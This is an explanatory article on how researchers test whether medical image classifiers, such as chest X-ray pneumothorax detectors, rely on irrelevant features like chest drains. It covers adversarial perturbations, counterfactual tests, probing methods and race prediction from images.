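# Testing whether an image classifier relies on features people would consider irrelevant

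## From small image changes to claims about what a model uses

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score for each possible category, such as dog or cat, or benign or malignant. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using constants learned from labelled examples. Researchers have built them for chest X-rays, retinal photographs, skin lesions and mammograms, and some match specialists on standard tests. But a classifier can give a correct answer for a bad reason. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier, approved in Europe as a medical device, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks on the skin with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% when outsiders tested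 it. Researchers look for such reasons by deliberately changing the image, which is called a perturbation, and checking whether the score changes.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

Consider a classifier for pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. A radiologist looks for the thin line of the lung's edge, with no lung markings beyond it. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues described in *CheXNet* (2017) a network that scores a chest X-ray for pneumothorax and 13 other findings. The program first shrinks the X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, each a number for brightness. Those numbers pass through 121 layers. A typical layer takes weighted sums over small patches of the layer before it and applies a simple non-linear step to the results. The last layer boils everything down to one raw number per disease, z, and a sigmoid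 function squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a raw value of 3 gives 0.95.

Training sets the weights. CheXNet learned from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, whose labels came from software that read the radiologists' written reports. For each image and disease, with y = 1 if the label is positive and y = 0 if not, training tries to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss small:

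$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the label is positive, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes which way each weight should move to lower the loss, moves each weight slightly that way, and repeats.

The formula contains only a score and a label. It has no term for where in the image the evidence lay or whether a doctor would accept it, so a classifier can lower the loss by using any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about photographs of animals, arguing that ears or a tail are no more natural for a classifier to use than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

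### What a good test result leaves open

Researchers usually evaluate a medical classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of diseased patients correctly flagged against the share of healthy patients falsely flagged, as the threshold for a positive answer loosens. The area is the probability that a randomly drawn diseased case scores above a randomly drawn healthy one (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, 2024). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. CheXNet reached 0.889 for pneumothorax on X-rays held out from training.

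A respectable overall score doesn't show how a network reached it. The common treatment for a pneumothorax is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors of a reproduction of CheXNet. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without them. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than those with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

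The CheXNet paper's example of a correctly detected pneumothorax is an X-ray of a patient with a chest tube in place. According to the caption, the network detected the pneumothorax from the abnormal lung. That may be true, but a network that had learned to find chest tubes could have given the same answer.

Later work found the same pattern to varying degrees. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports a much narrower gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, for MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text.

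A second warning sign is a drop in a classifier's performance on images from a new source. A difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is tested on is called distribution shift. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network with CheXNet's design on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

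The mix of patients explains part of this. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health, so a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by hospital alone gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. That rule doesn't help within a single hospital, and the network's AUC dropped to 0.805 and 0.733 when the hospitals were tested separately. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Compared with an even split, a tenfold imbalance improved results on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set contains the same coincidences, so a model that has learned them scores higher.

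All of this is only grounds for suspicion. Patients with drains may also differ from patients without them in how far the lung had collapsed or whether they were well enough to stand for the X-ray, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the drain.

### Changing the image instead of the patient

A perturbation test alters an image while keeping the patient the same. Makino and colleagues describe the general logic as removing some information from the input, seeing how the prediction changes, and inferring how much the model had used that information. The tests fall into four families according to what they change.

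Worst-case tests use a computer to search for the tiny change that most harms the classifier's answer. Other tests remove one kind of information from the whole image. Makino and colleagues, for example, blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and compared the effect on ten radiologists with the effect on neural networks. A third kind of test hides a region. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out the lungs in chest X-rays and found that networks still separated diseased from healthy cases well above chance. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds a control by blacking out the radiologist's box around a finding in one run and a box of about the same size elsewhere in another. The last kind of test edits a single feature. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses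 an image generator to add or remove a chest drain or a pacemaker without changing the disease.

### Finding the worst small change

The worst-case search needs some mathematics. Write x for the image, as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and δ for the perturbation. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

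A budget of 4/255 is common for ordinary images, and *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses it for medical ones. On a screen with 256 grey levels, each pixel can then become at most four levels lighter or darker. The budget applies to each pixel separately, so all 50,176 pixels of a CheXNet input can change by the full amount at once.

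An adversarial example is an image altered by a small, optimised perturbation that changes the model's answer but not the correct answer. The formal definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, requires only that the altered image lie within ε of the original and that the classifier's output differ. The accompanying text adds the condition that the correct answer stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues can check this condition in an artificial task, where a formula gives the correct answer for any input. Real images have no such formula, so researchers usually pick a small ε and assume that a person would still give the altered image its original label.

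The standard way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. It turns training around: the weights stay fixed, the pixels move, and the aim is to make the loss large. One step of the search is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

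In words:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
3. Keep only the sign, and move every pixel by the same small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the Π in the formula.
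5. Compute the gradient afresh at the new image and go round again.

With ε = 0.016 and α = 0.004, a pixel that starts at 0.500 can rise to 0.516 in four steps, and the projection cancels a fifth upward step. Stevinson and colleagues use steps of ε/4, 50 rounds and five fresh starts per image.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. As a rough illustration, suppose the raw value z responds to every pixel with a slope of 0.01, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. Within a budget of 4/255, a single pixel can shift z by about 0.00016. If all 50,176 pixels change in the direction that lowers z, the shifts add up to 7.9, enough to take a confident score of 0.95 below 0.01. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift z by about 0.035. Real networks are nonlinear, so the slopes change as the pixels do. This is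 why PGD takes many small steps, where an older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large one.

Experiments support the contrast between adversarial changes and random noise. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) compared the two on an image of a melanoma, using noise that left the image as similar to the original as the adversarial changes did. The noise only made a skin-lesion classifier less confident, while the adversarial changes made it give wrong answers with high confidence. Two of the networks in that study were right on 80 to 81% of clean images, but under attack the accuracy of one fell by 17% and the other by 25%.

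No search is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that the runs ended in different places with very similar losses, even after 100,000 restarts. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that some isolated, far worse point might exist.

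Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, ran PGD on a pneumothorax classifier trained on the same X-ray collection as CheXNet. On clean images its AUC was 0.937, though they compared pneumothorax only with X-rays labelled as having no finding, which is probably an easier task than CheXNet's. Twenty steps with ε = 0.02 cut the AUC to 0.000 and the accuracy from 94.9% to zero, while the classifier's average confidence was 100%. An AUC of zero is far worse than guessing, and means that every diseased X-ray scored below every healthy one, because the attack had pushed each image towards the wrong answer. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network of the same design, without access to the target, still cut the AUC to 0.014.

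### The argument

Results like these invite a conclusion about what the classifier had been using all along. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, draw it with some care: if the prediction changes while the clinician's reading does not, the classifier may depend on something other than the signs of disease. Laid out in steps, for the pneumothorax classifier:

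1. A change too small to see leaves the clinically relevant content of the X-ray, such as the edge of the collapsed lung, intact.
2. A classifier that used only that content would not change its answer.
3. This classifier changes its answer.

Therefore it uses something else.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, but the conclusion is unspecific. "Something else" could be a chest drain, a hospital's marker or a faint texture that no one has a name for, and a successful PGD attack alone does not show which.

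Premise 3 is an observation, and anyone with the model can check it. The other two are in dispute.

A small ε does not guarantee that a change is invisible or that it leaves the diagnosis unchanged, which counts against premise 1. Finlayson and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible based on their own inspection, and *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) does the same for chest X-rays at ε = 0.021. However, Pal and colleagues saw patterns across the lung fields in their own PGD images. They also showed a clinician X-rays altered in a different way, with an image generator. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a single-disease task and 73.8% in a task with many diseases.

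The dispute over premise 2 is about whether a classifier could use only the right content and still be easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to predictive patterns that people cannot see, which supports the argument, but they concede in a footnote that some adversarial examples arise in other ways. Stevinson and colleagues propose one such way. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so a small change to one feature also alters the readings of others. The classifier's answer might therefore change even if a radiologist would endorse every feature involved.

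## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone, with the rest of the image held fixed, would change the model's output. Write f(x) for the output on an image x, and x′ for the same image with only that feature changed, which is called a counterfactual image. The effect of the feature in that image is

$$\Delta(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

Much of the published evidence establishes something weaker than reliance. A study may show that a network's activations, the numbers it computes in its intermediate layers, encode the feature, or that the network makes more errors on images without the feature.

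The difference between reliance and accuracy is clearest when researchers add the feature themselves. In *DDxBasis* (2026), researchers drew a green dot on 90% of melanoma images and 5% of images of other skin lesions, then trained a classifier on them. They ran the classifier on each image with and without the dot and measured how much the dot raised the evidence for melanoma. When they moved the dots onto the other kinds of lesion, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis, fell by 25.1 points to 58.1%.

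A classifier trained without dots scored 84.6%, so good accuracy didn't require the dot. When the researchers disabled the component of the first classifier that carried most of the dot's effect, its accuracy rose to 78.0% on the swapped images and by 1.6 points on images with no dot. So a classifier can rely on a feature that makes it less accurate, and unchanged accuracy without a feature is no evidence that the classifier ignored it.

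### When either of two features is enough

Suppose one classifier labels an X-ray positive for pneumothorax if the image shows a collapsed lung or a chest drain, and another does so only if the image shows both.

| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | Typical patient | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | drain in place, lung still partly collapsed | positive | positive |
| yes | no | untreated pneumothorax | positive | negative |
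| no | yes | treated, lung expanded again | positive | negative |
| no | no | neither problem nor treatment | negative | negative |

Many patients with a chest drain have an expanded lung. In *Interpleural location of chest drain on ultrasound excludes pneumothorax*, doctors found a fully expanded lung after 80 of 106 drainages.

When an X-ray shows both a collapsed lung and a drain, erasing only the drain leaves the OR classifier's output positive because the lung is still collapsed. Repairing only the lung in the image also leaves the output positive, because the drain is still there. Removing one feature at a time therefore suggests that the classifier relies on neither, even though it uses no other features. The output turns negative only when both are removed, so for this image the classifier relies on the pair of features but not on either one individually.

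Under the AND rule, removing either feature from the same X-ray flips the answer, so removing one feature at a time reveals that the model relies on both. Adding one feature at a time to the X-ray of a patient who has neither doesn't reveal this, because a drain alone or a collapsed lung alone leaves the answer unchanged.

Looking at the raw value z instead of the final answer sometimes helps. Let L and D be 1 when the collapsed lung and the drain are present and 0 when they are not, and suppose z = −3 + 6L + 6D. With both present, z is 9. Removing either one lowers it to 3, which moves the score only from 0.9999 to 0.95. The answer stays the same, but the raw value exposes the effect of each feature. If instead z = −3 + 6 max(L, D), the raw value is 3 with one feature or both, and single removals find nothing even there. A researcher who makes all four versions of the image can tell these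 cases apart by calculating

$$I = z(1,1)-z(1,0)-z(0,1)+z(0,0)$$

where the first number in each bracket is L and the second is D. For the additive model I is 0. For the "max" model it is −6, and a negative value means that the features can stand in for each other. Replacing "max" with "min" gives an AND rule and an I of +6. The catch is the cost. Ten features that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and a redundant partner that nobody thought to remove will still hide the effect.

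### Reliance in one image and reliance on average

The OR classifier relies on the drain when the patient's lung has expanded again, but not when the lung is still collapsed. A claim about the whole model therefore requires averaging over images, usually the absolute value of Δ(x), so that increases in some patients don't cancel decreases in others. The result depends on which patients are included.

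The measured effect of a feature can depend on which patients are tested. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) used 6,258 X-rays from Munich of patients lying on their backs. Of these, 1,476 showed a pneumothorax and 4,782 did not, and 627 of those without a pneumothorax showed a chest tube. Suppose an OR classifier reports a pneumothorax whenever an X-ray shows a collapsed lung or a chest tube, and detects both perfectly. Erasing the tubes would change its answer for all 627 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax, which is 10% of the collection, but for none of those with a pneumothorax. A researcher who tested only patients with a pneumothorax would conclude that the tube had no effect.

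A classifier can rely on different features for different images. *DDxBasis* splits a classifier's output into four to six components, with no remainder. A typical decision rested mainly on one to three of them, and the main components usually differed between diagnoses. Averaging over all images can therefore make a feature look minor even if it decides most cases of one disease.

Reliance also differs from preference. When an image contains conflicting cues, such as the shape of one animal and the texture of another, the model's classification shows which cue influences it more, but the model may rely on the other cue as well.

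### Encoded but not necessarily used

To find out what a network's activations encode, researchers usually train a probe. They leave the network unchanged, collect its activations h for many images, and train a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as which scanner took the image. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y}=\sigma(v\cdot h+c)$$

where v is a list of learned weights, c is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is there. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later steps.

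For example, suppose a network has two activations, h₁, which measures the collapsed lung, and h₂, which identifies the scanner, and its disease output is z = 6h₁ − 3. A probe can recover the scanner perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ has no effect on the disease output. Information that the model ought to use can also be present but unused. *Lost in the Hype* (2026) cites probing work on models that combine an image network with a language model, where the image network's output still contained the information needed for the classification but the language model could not access it.

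A high probe score may not show that the model encodes the feature. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) warns that the score can reflect the probe's own capacity to fit the target. Probes can also learn shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe meant to report the colour of one particular node in a diagram scored 100% on patches containing coloured nodes by predicting the colour of the patch, whichever node it belonged to. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams without that node, labelled "not applicable".

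The distinction has practical consequences, because some auditing tools define a shortcut by encoding alone. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, use the criterion

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

The criterion is that the activations E still carry information about an attribute A, such as the patient's sex, once the diagnosis Y is known. Across seven networks applied to chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, although three of the 13 also reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Male and female chests differ in anatomy, so almost any detailed description of a chest X-ray will meet this criterion. Even a classifier whose output never varied with sex could meet it. The finding that networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray is also about what networks encode.

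### Comparing directions inside the network

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tries to get from encoding to use by comparing weights. In most image classifiers the last step is linear: the disease output is w·h + b, so w is the direction in which the activations must move to raise it fastest. A probe for the scanner, trained on the same activations, has a direction v of its own. The method measures the angle between them:

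$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value near 1 means the two outputs use the activations in the same way, and a value near 0 means the directions are perpendicular. Before making this comparison, the researchers discard directions in which the activations of real images hardly vary, keeping at least 50 directions and enough to account for 99% of the variance.

The method was tested on a network that classifies fetal ultrasound images by body part (head, abdomen, femur or thorax). A probe identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but its directions were nearly perpendicular to those for the body parts. They were still nearly perpendicular when a network was trained to predict both the scanner and the body part, which raised the AUC for the scanner to 0.997.

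The researchers then created a shortcut by discarding images until most pictures of each body part came from a single scanner. For example, 700 of the 1,000 femur images came from one scanner. The directions for scanner and body part moved closer together, most clearly in the network trained on both tasks, but stayed nearly perpendicular in a balanced control set. Accuracy stayed about the same, so it did not reveal the change that the method detected.

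In a network that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix, the method found moderate alignment with cervical length, an established sign of risk, and only weak alignment with the scanner. It also found strong alignment with birth weight, but the researchers dismissed this because the probe could barely predict birth weight (its AUC was 0.612), which leaves its direction with little meaning.

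They acknowledge that a large cosine doesn't show which way the dependence runs. The network may use signs of the scanner to recognise the femur, or the probe may use signs of the femur to guess the scanner. They also argue that a small cosine rules out the scanner as a shortcut, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that switching scanners raises h₁ by 0.5 and h₂ by 1, and that among images from the same scanner h₁ and h₂ each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear probe for the scanner then uses only h₂, because h₁ adds no information about the scanner once h₂ is known. If the disease output uses only h₁, the cosine is zero, yet switching scanners shifts the disease output.

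In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison between regions of the image. They rank the regions by estimated importance to a disease classifier and to a sex classifier, then test whether the two rankings agree. They describe the evidence as correlational, which seems right for both methods. Removing a feature from the activations and rerunning the remaining layers, as researchers have done for hospital site, matches the definition of reliance more closely.

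### What the chest-drain gap can show

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without them. Reliance on the drain would explain the difference, but so would three other causes they list: too few examples of one kind of case, less accurate labels for it, and signs that are harder to see.

They demonstrated two of these causes, rarity and label errors, with everyday photographs and a network trained to recognise broad categories such as marine mammals. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training set cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%. When they instead added errors to the dolphins' labels, accuracy fell to 73%. Neither change gave the network a new shortcut. In their chest X-rays, pneumothorax without a drain was rarer than pneumothorax with one, so rarity could have contributed there too.

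Severity is another possible explanation, because patients with drains may have larger pneumothoraces, which should be easier to detect. In newborns, *Can We Use Simple Radiographic Measurements to Predict Need for Intervention* found a strong association between a larger pneumothorax and the need for treatment. But size is a poor explanation in the Munich collection, where the share with a drain was 72% for gaps between lung and chest wall of less than 1 cm, 76% for 1 to 2 cm and 72% for more than 2 cm.

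Subgroups also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined mammograms and accounted for the overlap between race, age, breast density and visible findings. After this adjustment, distortion of the breast tissue was still significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but race and density were not.

A comparison is more informative if it also varies whether the patients without pneumothorax have a drain. An AUC compares positives with negatives, and in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* none of the negatives had a drain. Rudolph and colleagues used a public version of CheXNet to compare patients who had an untreated pneumothorax with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, and also made the reverse comparison. The table compares their results with the values for three idealised classifiers, which use only the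 lung, only the drain, or both with equal weight.

| Patients with pneumothorax | Patients without pneumothorax | Lung only | Drain only | Equal weight | CheXNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drain | no drain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80–0.88 |
| no drain | no drain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| no drain | drain | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.48–0.59 |

The ranges cover pneumothoraces of different sizes. The middle result comes from a separate group of emergency patients, who were X-rayed upright with no tubes or other foreign material in the image. A panel of trainee radiologists reached 0.964 on those X-rays, so the signs of pneumothorax were visible.

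In the bottom row, CheXNet ranked patients with a chest drain and no pneumothorax about level with patients who had an untreated pneumothorax, even when the untreated patients had a gap of more than 2 cm between lung and chest wall. If drains merely accompanied easier cases, the patients without a pneumothorax should still have scored low. This is strong evidence that CheXNet relies on drains, but the comparison is between different people, and a chest that recently needed a drain may differ in other ways, such as having air trapped under the skin.

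Comparing a classifier with human readers can help rule out differences in difficulty as the reason it does better on some images than on others. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, unaided readers found 78.4% of lung opacities when the X-ray also showed a medical device and 90.2% when it didn't. Software working alone, in its more sensitive setting, found 100% with a device and 96.7% without. The images with devices were evidently not easier for people, so ease is a weak explanation for the software's better result on them.

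Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for signs of the drain inside MedCLIP, the model with the much narrower gap. They trained 17 linear probes, attached at successive depths of its image network, to detect pneumothorax. For each group of patients, they plotted the probes' confidence, the distance of the score from 0.5. Confidence stayed low up to the 13th of 16 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the rest. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains.

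Earlier experiments with artificial marks had found that small, localised shortcuts show up in late layers, and Pedersen and colleagues take the late rise as a sign of such a shortcut. The evidence for this is weak. The probes predict pneumothorax, not the drain, and the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local detail that might become readable only in late layers. Distance from 0.5 also doesn't distinguish a confident yes from a confident no. The drain labels were unreliable too. Of five images without pneumothorax that the researchers inspected, three had a drain but were labelled as having none.

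*DDxBasis* shows directly that a performance gap can remain after the suspected cue is removed. Its chest X-ray classifier had an AUC 0.046 higher when the rotation of the film agreed with the usual pattern for a disease than when it went against it. Rotated films have black corners, so the researchers filled the corners in. The gap was then 0.051, which means that the corners had not caused it. The gap was much larger, 0.225, for whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, and *DDxBasis* concludes from that gap alone that the classifier relies on this feature. But X-rays taken from the front often come from the bedsides of sicker patients, so here too the two groups differ in more than one way.

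A classifier can also rely on a feature without performing worse when the feature is absent. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for the network's maker, tested a commercial network trained to detect 124 findings. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and no worse among patients without drains. But that subgroup excludes patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, who are the ones misclassified by an OR classifier, which reports a pneumothorax when it detects either a collapsed lung or a drain. An OR classifier that recognised every collapsed lung would score 1.0 in the subgroup. It would score about 0.96 over the whole test set, where about 180 X-rays showed a drain without an ordinary pneumothorax. The network's overall score of 0.981 is therefore evidence that it doesn't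 treat a drain as equivalent to a collapsed lung, but it could still rely on drains to a lesser degree.

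## When an image feature counts as irrelevant

A test can show that a classifier relies on a chest drain, but calling that a fault also requires judging the drain irrelevant to the diagnosis. Researchers use "irrelevant" in at least four senses. It can mean that people can't see the feature in the image, that experts see it but give it no weight, that it has no causal link to the disease, or that it predicts the disease at the hospital that supplied the training images but not at another hospital.

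A particular scanner's noise pattern is usually irrelevant in all four senses, but most features are irrelevant in only some of them.

| Feature and disease | Can people see it? | Do experts use it? | Causal link to the disease | Does it predict elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications, breast cancer | yes, at full resolution | yes | some tumours produce them | usually |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | yes | no | heart disease can lead to both | probably |
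| Chest drain, pneumothorax | yes | no | doctors insert it as treatment | depends on how many patients already have treatment |
| Scanner noise, any disease | rarely | no | none | only by coincidence |
| Optic disc size, glaucoma | yes | as context | weak or disputed | varies with the population |
| Retinal pattern, heart disease | perhaps not | not yet | plausible | needs testing |

Microcalcifications are specks of calcium, often well under a millimetre wide, that can be the earliest sign of breast cancer. Radiologists diagnose an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) from its width, which they can measure whether or not the patient has a pacemaker. Glaucoma enlarges the hollow in the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A naturally large disc also has a larger hollow, so eye doctors allow for the disc's size without treating a large disc as a sign of disease.

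The causal sense is harder to apply than it seems, because a chest drain is an effect of the disease, but so is nearly everything a radiologist looks for. The drain appears only after a doctor has made the diagnosis, so it can't help anyone make it. Defining clinical relevance by known anatomy or physiology excludes the drain, but it also excludes real signs that nobody has discovered yet. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives two possible examples. Neural networks have predicted blood pressure, smoking and major cardiac events from photographs of the retina, and patients' pain from knee X-rays. High blood pressure damages retinal vessels, so at least part of what the retinal networks detect is probably physiological.

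A classifier can rely on an irrelevant feature and still do well at a second hospital. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and found higher odds of fluid, an enlarged heart and several other findings when the beam had entered from the front of the chest instead of the back. X-rays taken from the front often come from sicker patients, so the direction of the beam can still predict disease at a new hospital, although it is not part of any disease. Many studies don't test their models at a second hospital at all. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173.

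### Race prediction and invisible information

Race prediction is the best-documented case of a model using information that experts can't see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a genetic one. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.91 to 0.98 when they tested each network on the other two collections. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

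Radiologists generally assume they can't tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test any radiologists, but the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* states that they do no better than chance. Similarly, Achara and colleagues point out that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably.

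Obvious explanations accounted for little of the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, and bone shows up in the brightest pixels, so the researchers capped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one image collection and 0.945 in another.

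They then filtered the X-rays by level of detail. A Fourier transform, written 𝓕, expresses an image as a sum of waves. Broad waves carry the overall shapes and narrow waves carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the broad waves, those inside a circle of diameter d:

$$x_{\text{low}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_d\cdot\mathcal F(x)\big),\qquad M_d(u,v)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le d/2\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

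Here u and v count the waves across and down the image, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the remaining waves back into a picture. A high-pass filter uses 1 − M in place of M. With low-pass filtering, performance fell sharply only at a diameter of about 10, when the picture was badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although by then the researchers, including radiologists, could not tell that the image was an X-ray.

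The table gives further results, mostly from an earlier version of the study by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*. Unaltered X-rays gave an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 with the type of network used for most of these tests. The ranges cover different racial groups or different versions of the same change.

| Change to the X-ray | Network retrained on changed images? | AUC for race |
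|---|---|---|
| Keep one narrow band of detail, five bands from coarse to fine | yes | 0.84–0.87 |
| Keep only a sixth, still finer band | yes | 0.75 |
| Shrink to 160 × 160 pixels | yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Shrink to 32 × 32 pixels | yes | 0.78–0.79 |
| Shrink to 4 × 4 pixels | yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Black out one of nine squares | yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Keep only one of nine squares | yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Add random noise | no | 0.74–0.80 |
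| Blur | no | 0.64–0.72 |

The middle column matters for interpretation because a network trained afresh on filtered X-rays shows what information survives the filter, but not which information the original network relied on. Almost any band of detail is enough on its own, so the original network could have been using one band or all of them. In the noise and blur tests, the researchers gave altered images to a network that had never seen any, so part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

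No one has fully explained what carries the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether it lies in the grey levels rather than the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that a count of how many pixels have each grey level, which discards all structure, is enough to predict race. They also cite *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) as evidence that how the X-ray was taken, such as the direction of the beam, contributes a good deal. But Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction still worked among images from a single hospital or type of equipment.

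*RadDiff* (2026) compares X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White with X-rays it had confidently labelled Asian, using a method that describes the differences in words. It concludes that the classifier's cues are largely non-biological. But the method will tend to miss differences that have no name, such as a slight shift in the distribution of greys.

The racial information in a 4 × 4 image is "invisible" in a different sense from the perturbations in the central argument. Anyone can see the image's sixteen grey squares, but no one would think to read a patient's race from them. The perturbations are supposed to be too faint to see. The race studies are strong evidence that a classifier can use patterns no expert would recognise, but they don't show that a perturbation of a few grey levels could reverse those patterns.

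These studies show that disease classifiers encode race, but not that they rely on it. Banerjee and colleagues trained a probe for race on the activations of a disease classifier, and it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen did the same with a network trained only on frontal X-rays, one per patient, and got 0.639, or 0.623 on X-rays from another hospital. They also summarise earlier work which found that disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose had added little to the encoding of race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes for different groups. That claim goes beyond their experiments, which never altered the racial signal in an X-ray to see whether the disease score changed.

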